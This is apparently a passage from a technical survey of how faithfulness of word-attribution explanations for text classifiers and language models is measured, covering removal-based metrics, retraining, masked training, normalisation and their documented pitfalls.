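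*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Suppose a developer retrains a classifier, and the new model is equally accurate but ranks "customer" and "service" in the opposite order. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one model or leave the two words unranked. This also applies to linear bag-of-words models, even though their scores add up exactly.

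## Measuring faithfulness by removing words

Researchers have no correct word scores to check a transformer's attributions against, so they usually remove the words that an attribution ranks highest and record how much the model's output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that later studies use widely. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-ranked words:

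$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

If the chosen words are good, removing them lowers the classifier's output a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only them lowers it little or not at all (low sufficiency).

Both measures depend on the number of words in $r$. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number that people had highlighted in each dataset, and also reported an average over several sizes, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The idea came from Samek and colleagues, who had removed regions of an image in order of importance and measured the output after each step. If $r_k$ is the set of words removed by step $k$ and there are $K$ steps, then

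$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r_k)\big]$$

DeYoung and colleagues used five steps, at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Putting $m(r_k)$ in the formula gives the corresponding average for sufficiency.

### A four-word review

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Great film, superb cast" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and an attribution ranks the words "great", "superb", "film", "cast", in that order. Each step in the table removes or keeps one more word. The probabilities are invented.

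| Top words | Left after removing them | Probability | Fall | Probability if only they are kept | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | great film superb cast | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| great | film superb cast | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| great, superb | film cast | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| great, superb, film | cast | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0 |
| all four | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |

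For the top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.01. The AOPC is the average of the first column of falls, 1.31/5 = 0.26. The same average for sufficiency is 0.51/5 = 0.10.

Another attribution might rank "film" second and "superb" third. Removing its top two words leaves "superb cast". If the classifier gives that text 0.91, comprehensiveness is only 0.04 and the AOPC falls to 0.19. The first attribution scores higher on both measures, as it should.

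### From a fall in output to a better ranking

The argument for these measures has three steps:

1. An attribution ranks the words by their importance to the model.
2. Removing an important word changes the output.
3. So if removing one attribution's top words changes the output more than removing another's, its ranking is better.

A developer can rank the words in an attribution by their signed contributions or by size alone, ignoring the signs. In "The film was not great", which the five-word model labelled positive, "not" has the second-largest contribution but counts against the label. Removing it raises the probability of "positive" from 0.73 to 0.88, so ranking by size would lower an accurate attribution's score. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) tested rankings with and without signs on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They masked words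 in order of importance and measured how far the classifier's performance fell below its level with random words masked. On short film-review sentences, integrated gradients scored 31.8 with signs and 13.7 without. Gradient times input scored 7.1 without signs and −3.7 with them, which is worse than random.

A ranking also discards the sizes of the scores. Two attributions that give the same top two words have the same comprehensiveness when those words are removed, even if one scores them 0.9 and 0.1 and the other scores them 0.5 and 0.5.

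Removing an important word may not change the output if other words carry the same information, as with "great" and "excellent" earlier. In a long text, a developer may have to remove many words before the last redundant one is gone, and a random selection can then do as well as a sensible one. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) gives the example of a medical abstract about the drug aliskiren. The top fifth of words according to DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input, included several repetitions of the drug's name, "from" and "in". On a scale where blanking the whole text scores 1, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was 0.813, compared with 0.853 for random scores.

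### Texts unlike the training data

The fragment "film cast" does not look like a review, so training has done little to determine the model's output for it. If the developer retrained the classifier with another random seed, it might give every real review the same score as before but give this fragment 0.75 instead of 0.55. Comprehensiveness for the top two words would then drop from 0.40 to 0.20.

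Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large such effects can be in an image classifier with 76.7% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on images altered in this way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the original classifier had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar. They concluded that without retraining, nobody can tell whether a fall in accuracy comes from lost information or unfamiliar inputs.

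In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) thought this argument incomplete. For a given trained model, the cause of the fall is clear, because only the features were removed. A model whose training data included such reduced inputs would be a different model. They objected instead that people expect word scores to reflect what the model learned from data, whereas its output on unfamiliar text also depends on the random starting weights and the settings the developer chose. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a mask token, which never occurs in the training data. The model's output for that token was not determined by any training example, yet it affects every word's score.

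A developer could also exploit these outputs deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether an input is a full or a reduced text and alters the output for reduced ones. On a dataset about medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. Ordinary training wouldn't produce such an extreme change, but the example shows that comprehensiveness can rise more than tenfold without the words being ranked any better.

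### Deleting, masking and replacing

The result also depends on how the developer removes a word. Hase and colleagues compared five ways:

- deleting the word, so that the text becomes shorter;
- putting a mask token in its place;
- setting its embedding to zero;
- leaving it in the text but blocking all attention to it;
- averaging the output over words that a language model considers likely in that position.

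They removed the same random 20, 50 or 80% of tokens in each way, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and for natural language inference, with ten random seeds for each. Because each method removed the same words, they took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the reduced texts were less familiar. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. On film reviews, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. Averaging over likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option, which is surprising because it was the only option that produced ordinary text. This may be because likely words can add misleading evidence, for example if "great" fills a gap left by "dull".

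Choosing the mildest form of removal reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. BERT's pretraining included the mask token, but mostly in texts with about 15% of their tokens masked, whereas a sufficiency test may mask 95% of the words.

### Retraining on reduced texts

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make reduced inputs familiar by training on them, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

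1. Compute attributions for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-ranked features, for example the top 30%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training set and measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.
4. Repeat with other percentages, and compare the results with those for random rankings.

On three image datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random. Only methods that used the squares or the variance of many noisy gradient estimates clearly did better. The experiments took considerable computation, because Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks for each setting.

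Retraining also produces a different network from the one the developer wanted to explain. In a check on artificial data, Hooker and colleagues generated 16 features that shared a common disturbance, of which only four contained information about the label. They then tested the worst possible ranking, with the other twelve at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those twelve features were replaced, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all twelve had been replaced. But the twelve features can act as suppressors, like "member" in the two-website example, so the original model probably did rely on them. If so, the fall without retraining correctly reflected that reliance. Retraining tests whether the remaining features contain enough information for the task, not whether the original model used the removed ones.

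Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the procedure to text and accounted for redundant words. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it", the sentiment is still clear from "liked" after "great" is masked. If the original model didn't use "liked", a faithful attribution could rank it low, but a retrained model can start using it. They therefore recomputed the attributions each time they masked another 10% of the tokens and retrained the model, so that "liked" would rank highest once "great" was masked. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, this gave the same result as the correct ranking.

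The test was run on eight datasets. Scores are percentages of the best possible score, and random rankings score 0. For RoBERTa on film reviews, integrated gradients scored 35% and plain gradients 25%. On an artificial question-answering task, plain gradients scored 34% and integrated gradients −28%. No method was best in every case, and integrated gradients did not reliably beat plain gradients despite taking about 50 times as much computation.

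Masking words before retraining can also reveal the labels to the new model. Suppose an attribution marks "bad" as evidence for the label "negative", and the developer masks it in the negative reviews. Any "bad" that remains is now probably in a positive review, so the new model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive label. This makes a good attribution look worse than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that recomputing the attributions reduces the problem but does not remove it.

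The results are also hard to use for comparing methods, because smoothing a method's attributions can improve its score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the attributions for images before running the test. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about what the model computes, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another kind of smoothing did so in 74. A likely reason is that blurred attributions cause the test to remove solid areas, whose content the surrounding pixels cannot replace. Removing solid areas improves the score even when the ranking is uninformative. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Song and colleagues tested only images, but spreading attributions over neighbouring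 words might improve results in the same way, because the test would then remove whole phrases.

### Training on masked texts

Another solution is to train the model on reduced texts before explaining it. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, keeping the label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between most ways of removing a word almost disappeared. Unlike retraining, this method lets a developer test a single explanation of the model in use.

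Masked training also changed the scores of the attribution methods. On the inference dataset, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost always preserve the label. With ordinary training, Anchors had better sufficiency, at 11.9 points against 20.0 for LIME (lower is better). With masked training, LIME did better, at 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors, so a developer who had tested only the ordinary model would have chosen Anchors instead.

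Hase and colleagues included random search as a comparison. It tries up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best on the measure itself. On the same dataset, it reached a sufficiency of −1.5 with ordinary training, meaning that the model was more confident about the selected fragments than about the full texts. With masked training, the sufficiency was 15.4, so the earlier result had apparently depended on fragments that made the ordinary model unjustifiably confident. Across the five datasets in the main comparison, random search still beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten cases. A good score may therefore reflect only an extensive search.

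In 2023, Madsen and colleagues extended masked training to every level of removal. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share, from 0 to 100%, of each text in the other half. RoBERTa lost no accuracy across 16 datasets but needed about twice as many passes through the training data. They also tested whether masked texts still fell outside the model's training distribution, by comparing its internal activations for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts. Only models trained with masking passed consistently. The test can detect texts outside the distribution but can't prove that a text is within it.

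Methods that work by masking words did best in this test. On film-review sentences, leaving out one word at a time scored 51.6, compared with 31.8 for integrated gradients and about 12 for plain gradients. This was expected, because the test also masks words. A search that directly optimised the order of masking scored 56.4. Madsen and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a developer can use a trustworthy measure to find better explanations. But if the measure is flawed, the search will find explanations that score well because of the flaw.

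Masked training has to happen before deployment, and it produces a different model from the one the developer would otherwise have used. It makes the model's faithfulness measurable, which is different from designing the model to be faithful. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to remove the influence of the random seed. The version that covers every level of masking needs a mask token, which decoder-only language models such as Llama do not normally have.

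### Random partial masking

Zhao and Aletras proposed a fix that needs no training. They randomly set some coordinates of each word's embedding to zero instead of removing whole words. If the word's attribution score is $a_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1, they keep each coordinate with probability $a_i$ to test sufficiency and $1 - a_i$ to test comprehensiveness. A word with a score of 0.9 keeps about 691 of its 768 coordinates in the sufficiency test and about 77 in the comprehensiveness test. This method doesn't require choosing how many words to remove, and it takes the sizes of the scores into account.

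Let $\Delta(x')$ be the fall in the label's probability when $x'$ replaces the original text, counting any rise as zero, and let $\Delta(0)$ be the fall when every embedding is zero. Then

$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta(x'_{\text{removed}})}{\Delta(0)}, \qquad \text{soft sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\Delta(x'_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta(0)}$$

Higher values are better for both.

Zhao and Aletras judged the measures by how often each gave a real attribution method a higher score than random numbers, using five methods and four datasets. Soft comprehensiveness did so 53% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency 46% of the time, compared with 35%. The soft measures were better, but even the highest figure is only slightly above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because they count as failures and treating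 every rise as zero produces them. The comparison also assumes that real attribution methods are more faithful than random numbers, but the retraining tests on images cast doubt on that for some methods.

Partial masking doesn't guarantee familiar inputs either. An embedding with half its coordinates missing does not belong to any word.

Zhao and Shan adapted the soft measures to language models in 2024. Their version randomly keeps or blanks whole embeddings and measures the change in the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Researchers have since used soft measures to promote new methods. *Noiser* (2025), for example, uses the sum of soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency as the faithfulness score.

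### Higher scores keep more words

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a bias in these measures. If each word is kept with a probability equal to its score, the expected share of words kept is the average score. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more of the text and gets better sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is also biased, because higher scores remove more words. The table shows the paper's results for Llama on long film reviews. Value zeroing measures the effect of blanking a token inside the network, and Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

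| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second because they kept ten times as many words as value zeroing, not because they identified the right ones.

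Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text so that the average over its $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

All methods then keep the same expected share of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for target shares from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them exactly half as much. With a target mean of 0.5, the first set stays as it is. The second set has to be raised to a power of about 0.48, which turns its scores into 0.64, 0.56, 0.46 and 0.33. Both sets now keep two words on average, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is smaller in the second. The remedy equalises the amount of text kept, but the comparison still depends on the scale of the original scores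 unless the developer first puts them all on a common scale.

Huang and Chan tested nine sets of scores, including random ones, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification and two text-generation datasets. Random scores now had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as they should. No real method clearly led on sufficiency, and only gradient times input was among the top three on both models. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat at least two real methods on each model.

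Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but there are reasons to doubt its lead. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan tried several settings for how many of the network's layers it uses and kept the one that scored best on these same measures. The lead also depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. On one model, comprehensiveness values for BoolQ were mostly around 2, several times those for the other datasets, so BoolQ dominated the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM does not lead on either model. When Huang and Chan froze the attention weights at their values for the original text, it led on only one model.

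The real methods outperformed random scores only when the target was above about 0.5, so the tests with little text remaining did not distinguish them from chance. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need more context to do the task or because the methods rank the most important words wrongly.

### Whether the measures agree

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. Some disagreement is reasonable, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different things. In the four-word review, "great" has an excellent sufficiency of 0.05 and a poor comprehensiveness of 0.03.

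DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, gradients and attention on five datasets with classifiers built on BERT. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on every dataset. Gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness on all five datasets, but worse on sufficiency on four of them. On the inference dataset, attention was better than random attributions on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

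Huang and Chan also ran two tests that use only how the scores rank the words. One test deletes words from the full text, and the other adds them to an empty text. In both, they recorded how often the label differed from the original. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from their averages for the nine sets of scores, is 0.63 for Llama and 0.33 for Mistral. Some of that agreement comes from random scores, which were at or near the bottom in both tests.

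Retraining and masked training are meant to solve the same problem, but they do not always rank attribution methods the same way. On film-review sentences with unsigned scores, both ranked integrated gradients first, plain gradients second and gradient times input third. On an artificial question-answering task, integrated gradients came first of the three with masked training and last with retraining.

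The sharpest conflict is between the ordinary and soft versions of comprehensiveness. Zhao and Aletras report how often each of five attribution methods beat random numbers. Ranking the methods by these figures gives almost the same order for ordinary and soft sufficiency, with a correlation of 0.9, but the correlation for ordinary and soft comprehensiveness is −0.8. DeepLIFT ranks first on soft comprehensiveness and fourth on the ordinary version. These correlations are rough, because there are only five methods and they differ by a few percentage points, but a developer choosing a method by comprehensiveness would get nearly opposite rankings from the two versions.

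## Comparing explanation quality across models and tasks

A developer choosing between two classifiers may prefer the one whose word scores are more faithful, but comparing the models' comprehensiveness and sufficiency may not identify it. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) showed in *Normalized AOPC* that one model can do better on these measures even when the word scores for both are exactly right.

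### Two models with exact word scores

Their example has two linear models that take four words, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1.0 for a text with all four words, and the correct word scores are the weights. Edin and colleagues remove the words one at a time and average the fall in output over the four steps. They remove the highest-ranked word first for comprehensiveness (higher is better) and the lowest-ranked first for sufficiency (lower is better). This average is the AOPC without the starting point that DeYoung and colleagues include.

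| Words removed | $f_1$, highest first | $f_2$, highest first | $f_1$, lowest first | $f_2$, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The second model does better on both measures because it relies mostly on one word. This can be a practical advantage, since highlighting a single word accounts for 70% of its output but only 40% of the first model's. This concentration is unrelated to the accuracy of the scores, though, and Edin and colleagues recommend measuring concentration separately, using entropy.

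The way a model combines words also affects the result. Suppose an OR model adds 0.7 if the first or second word is present and 0.3 if the third or fourth is, while an AND model adds the same amounts only if both words of a pair are present. Removing the first word costs the AND model 0.7 immediately, but the OR model loses nothing until the second word is gone too. Trying every order of removal gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking of the words could achieve:

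| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR model | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND model | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for the AND model has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, higher than the 0.60 of the best possible ranking for the OR model.

### Scores relative to each model's limits

Edin and colleagues propose to measure where a score lies between these two limits:

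$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

(The formula in their paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but their algorithm subtracts the lower one.) Both linear models now score 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, the best possible values.

Normalising can also reverse a comparison. Suppose an attribution method swaps the top two words in each linear model. Comprehensiveness falls to 0.725 for the first model and 0.775 for the second, so the second still looks better explained. After normalising, the scores are 0.90 and 0.77, so the first looks better explained. The swap is a more serious error in the second model, where the top word has a weight of 0.7 and the second word only 0.2.

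However, normalised scores can still favour some models over others. In the OR model, the ranking with the best comprehensiveness puts the first two words at the top. Its sufficiency is 0.40, while another ranking reaches 0.325, so its normalised sufficiency is 0.27 instead of 0. No ranking of the four words is best on both measures, so an additive model still has an advantage if a developer considers the two scores together.

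Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat two formulas as versions of the same criterion if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, even if the scale and shift vary with the text and the model. By this definition, ordinary and normalised AOPC are the same criterion, because they always rank two attributions for the same text and model in the same order. Normalising can change a ranking only when someone averages over texts or compares models. Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, and that the purpose of an explanation has to justify them.

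### How the rankings change

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation because even twelve words have 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

The tests covered twelve public models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with eight attribution methods and five datasets. Three datasets contain reviews (Yelp, IMDB and SST-2), one has news articles sorted by topic (AG News), and one has sentence pairs for natural language inference (SNLI). On the same short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of the score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for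 the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

The table shows how well the rankings before and after normalising agree, measured by Kendall's τ (1 means identical rankings).

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
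| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising barely changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model, as expected, because the formula preserves their order on every text. In nine of the ten comparisons, it changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. The AG News and SNLI results are rough because each included only three models, so a single swap in the ranking has a large effect.

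Edin and colleagues found eleven studies from leading conferences and journals that had compared unnormalised scores across models, and question the conclusions of all eleven. Several of these studies proposed ways to train or design models to make them easier to explain. If such training makes a model rely on fewer words, comprehensiveness can rise without the attributions becoming more accurate. One of the eleven is Hase and colleagues' work on masked training. Their comparisons of LIME with Anchors within one model are not affected, but their comparisons between the ordinary and the retrained model are. The published averages alone are not enough to determine how many of the eleven conclusions would change.

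Large differences between models remained after normalising. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa fits the assumptions of the attribution methods less well, but they did not test this. The models may also react differently to texts full of mask tokens. Normalised scores depend on such texts as much as ordinary scores do, and the search for the limits might favour orders that produce strange fragments. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token instead, which may change the output even when it replaces an unimportant word.

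### A bag-of-words model and a network with equal accuracy

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, had already chosen not to compare two kinds of model by deleting words. They trained both on 11,314 newsgroup posts about twenty topics. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a bag-of-words model that gives each word a fixed weight for each topic, as logistic regression does. The other was a convolutional network, which applies learned filters to the embeddings of two neighbouring words at a time and keeps each filter's highest value in the text. The SVM classified 80.10% of the test posts correctly and the network 80.19%.

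They computed word scores for both models using layer-wise relevance propagation. For the SVM, this gives each word its contribution plus an equal share of the bias. They listed the thirty highest-scoring words for each topic. The network's list for medicine began with "symptoms", "treatments" and "medication", and its list for space with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA". The SVM's lists included some odd words, such as "she" (20th for medicine) and the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho" (7th, 13th and 20th for space).

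These words are on the lists for different reasons. "She" occurs 18 times in one medical post. The list apparently ranks words by their highest score in any single post, and ranking by average contribution would probably move "she" down. The names, like "caltech" in the smaller newsgroup example, are useful to the classifier but unrelated to the topic. Of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training posts, 79.1% are in posts about space, and "nicho" occurs in nine posts, all about space.

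In a heatmap of one post, the SVM also gave large scores to "the", "is" and "of", and scored "sickness" and "distress" as evidence against medicine. The bias may partly explain those negative scores, since a negative bias shared equally among the words can turn a weak positive contribution negative. The network highlighted fewer words, and most were related to the topic. The SVM ignores words that never occurred in the training posts, such as "weightlessness", but the network could score them because its embeddings came from a much larger collection of text.

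Arras and colleagues gave two reasons for not comparing the models by deletion. First, removing words can affect different classifiers very differently, as the AND and OR models also illustrate. Second, deleting a word from a bag of words does not have the same effect as setting its embedding to zero in a network.

The researchers deleted words from the input to three versions of the network, whose filters covered one, two or three words. Accuracy fell faster for the versions with longer filters. The researchers inferred that longer filters respond to phrases, so that losing one word also obscures its neighbours. They did not conclude that these versions had better explanations.

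### The explanatory power index

To compare the SVM with the network, Arras and colleagues devised a score that requires no deletion:

1. For each test post, compute the word scores for the topic that the model predicts.
2. Combine the scores into a summary vector. For the network, this is the sum of the word embeddings, each multiplied by its score. For the SVM, it is the list of the word scores, with one position for each of the 70,631 words in the vocabulary.
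3. Scale the vectors to the same length and split the posts into two halves. Classify each post in one half by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the other.
4. Repeat this for ten random splits, try different numbers of neighbours, and report the highest average accuracy.

They call the result the explanatory power index. Their preferred version for the network keeps a separate score for each of the 300 coordinates of a word's embedding, instead of one score per word, and multiplies each score by the matching coordinate.

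| Summary vector | Network | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| One score per coordinate | 0.8076 | – |
| One score per word | 0.7847 | 0.7978 |
| TF-IDF values instead of scores | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |

Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is more explainable than the SVM, based on scores of 0.8076 and 0.7978, a difference that is significant only at the 0.10 level. But the SVM does better when each word has a single score, as in a highlight.

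The index is also a poor measure of faithfulness. Suppose an explanation ignored the text and encoded only the predicted topic. Posts with the same prediction would be nearest neighbours, so the vote would usually return that prediction. Since the predictions are right about 80% of the time, this explanation would score about 0.80, as much as the real ones. The index measures how useful the scored words are for sorting posts by topic, and part of that usefulness comes from the embeddings. The comparison is still informative about the word lists, since a librarian who wanted keywords for each post might well prefer the network's. But it doesn't show that the network's scores describe its computation more accurately than the SVM's contributions describe the SVM. The SVM's contributions describe its computation exactly.

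### Sentiment, topics and sentence pairs

Tasks differ in how much the label depends on combinations of words, so quality scores can differ between tasks even if the attributions are equally accurate. A long film review often resembles the OR model, because several words express the same opinion and any one of them may be enough. Sentence pairs are often closer to the AND model. In one pair from the e-SNLI dataset, labelled "contradiction", an adult "holds a stick" in the first sentence and is "empty-handed" in the second. Deleting either phrase removes the conflict. As with "not good", separate scores for the two phrases cannot show that the label depends on both together. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares word scores with scores for pairs of words and pairs of phrases, which can connect the two sentences.

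Removal tests work less well on sentence pairs labelled "neutral", where neither sentence supports or contradicts the other. Deleting words seldom creates a relation where there was none, so the label tends to stay the same however good the attribution is. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* that neutral pairs generally had lower comprehensiveness than contradictory ones, and concluded that the measure's usefulness depends on the task.

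*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was an early systematic comparison across tasks. It applied nine variants of attribution methods to BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The tasks were inference on e-SNLI, sentiment in film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and sentiment in tweets. The faithfulness test masked 10% more of the words at each step, starting with the highest-ranked, and computed the area under the performance curve. A lower area means performance fell sooner. The table gives the best score any method reached, with the classifier's F1 score on full texts in brackets, as a percentage.

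| Model | Inference | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 37.1 (89) | 49.1 (86) | 37.0 (78) |
| Convolutional network | 31.6 (77) | 49.0 (77) | 35.6 (73) |
| LSTM | 38.0 (79) | 35.9 (57) | 36.8 (73) |
| Random word scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

For BERT, the best methods clearly beat random scores on inference and tweets, but on film reviews the best one beat them by only 0.2 points, probably because long reviews contain many redundant words.

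Comparing the rows is less safe. The LSTM appears to have by far the best explanations for film reviews, but its F1 score on that task was only 57, so its curve started much lower than BERT's. The same problem affects the convolutional network on inference. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that its good faithfulness scores come from its simple architecture, but it also scored 12 points below BERT on full texts.

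### Task differences in recent language models

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing each attribution with random sets of tokens on the same text and model. It keeps only the 20% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest, records how much of the model's output remains, and repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, so an uninformative attribution should get about 50%.

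Keeping only the top word gives a win rate of 75% for both of the linear models at the start. The top word beats each of the other three words, and the quarter of random draws that pick the top word itself count as ties, not wins. The win rate therefore treats the two models equally, but it doesn't measure how close an attribution comes to the best possible one.

They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and LFM2 (2025). They removed the other 80% of tokens by either deleting them or replacing them with tokens from other texts. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over the seven models.

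| Dataset | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradients, deletion | Range across models (attention, deletion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 57 | 53 | 47 | 45–68 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 69 | 74 | 65 | 44–95 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 73 | 66 | 59 | 64–86 |
| AG News (topics) | 56 | 54 | 49 | 48–71 |

Attributions did best on long reviews and sentence pairs, and were often close to chance on short reviews and topics. When tested by deletion, they did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In some short reviews, gradients ranked the word "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous".

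The good result for long reviews does not necessarily contradict that of Atanasova and colleagues, because the tests measure different things. If a review contains ten favourable words, removing three of them changes little, while keeping only the right three may preserve the label better than keeping a random selection. The models and attribution methods also differed.

Differences between tasks in one model do not reliably appear in another. When Basu and Chakraborty tested BERT, LIME significantly beat random sets on 11% of the short reviews but on none of the long ones. Plain gradients did so on 57% of the long reviews but on none of the short ones. No method significantly beat random sets on any of the sentence pairs, the task on which attention had done best in the larger models.

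The token removal method can matter as much as the task. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement, so it looks very good in one test and worse than random in the other. For Qwen 2.5, the win rate was 77% with both methods. Changing the method moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

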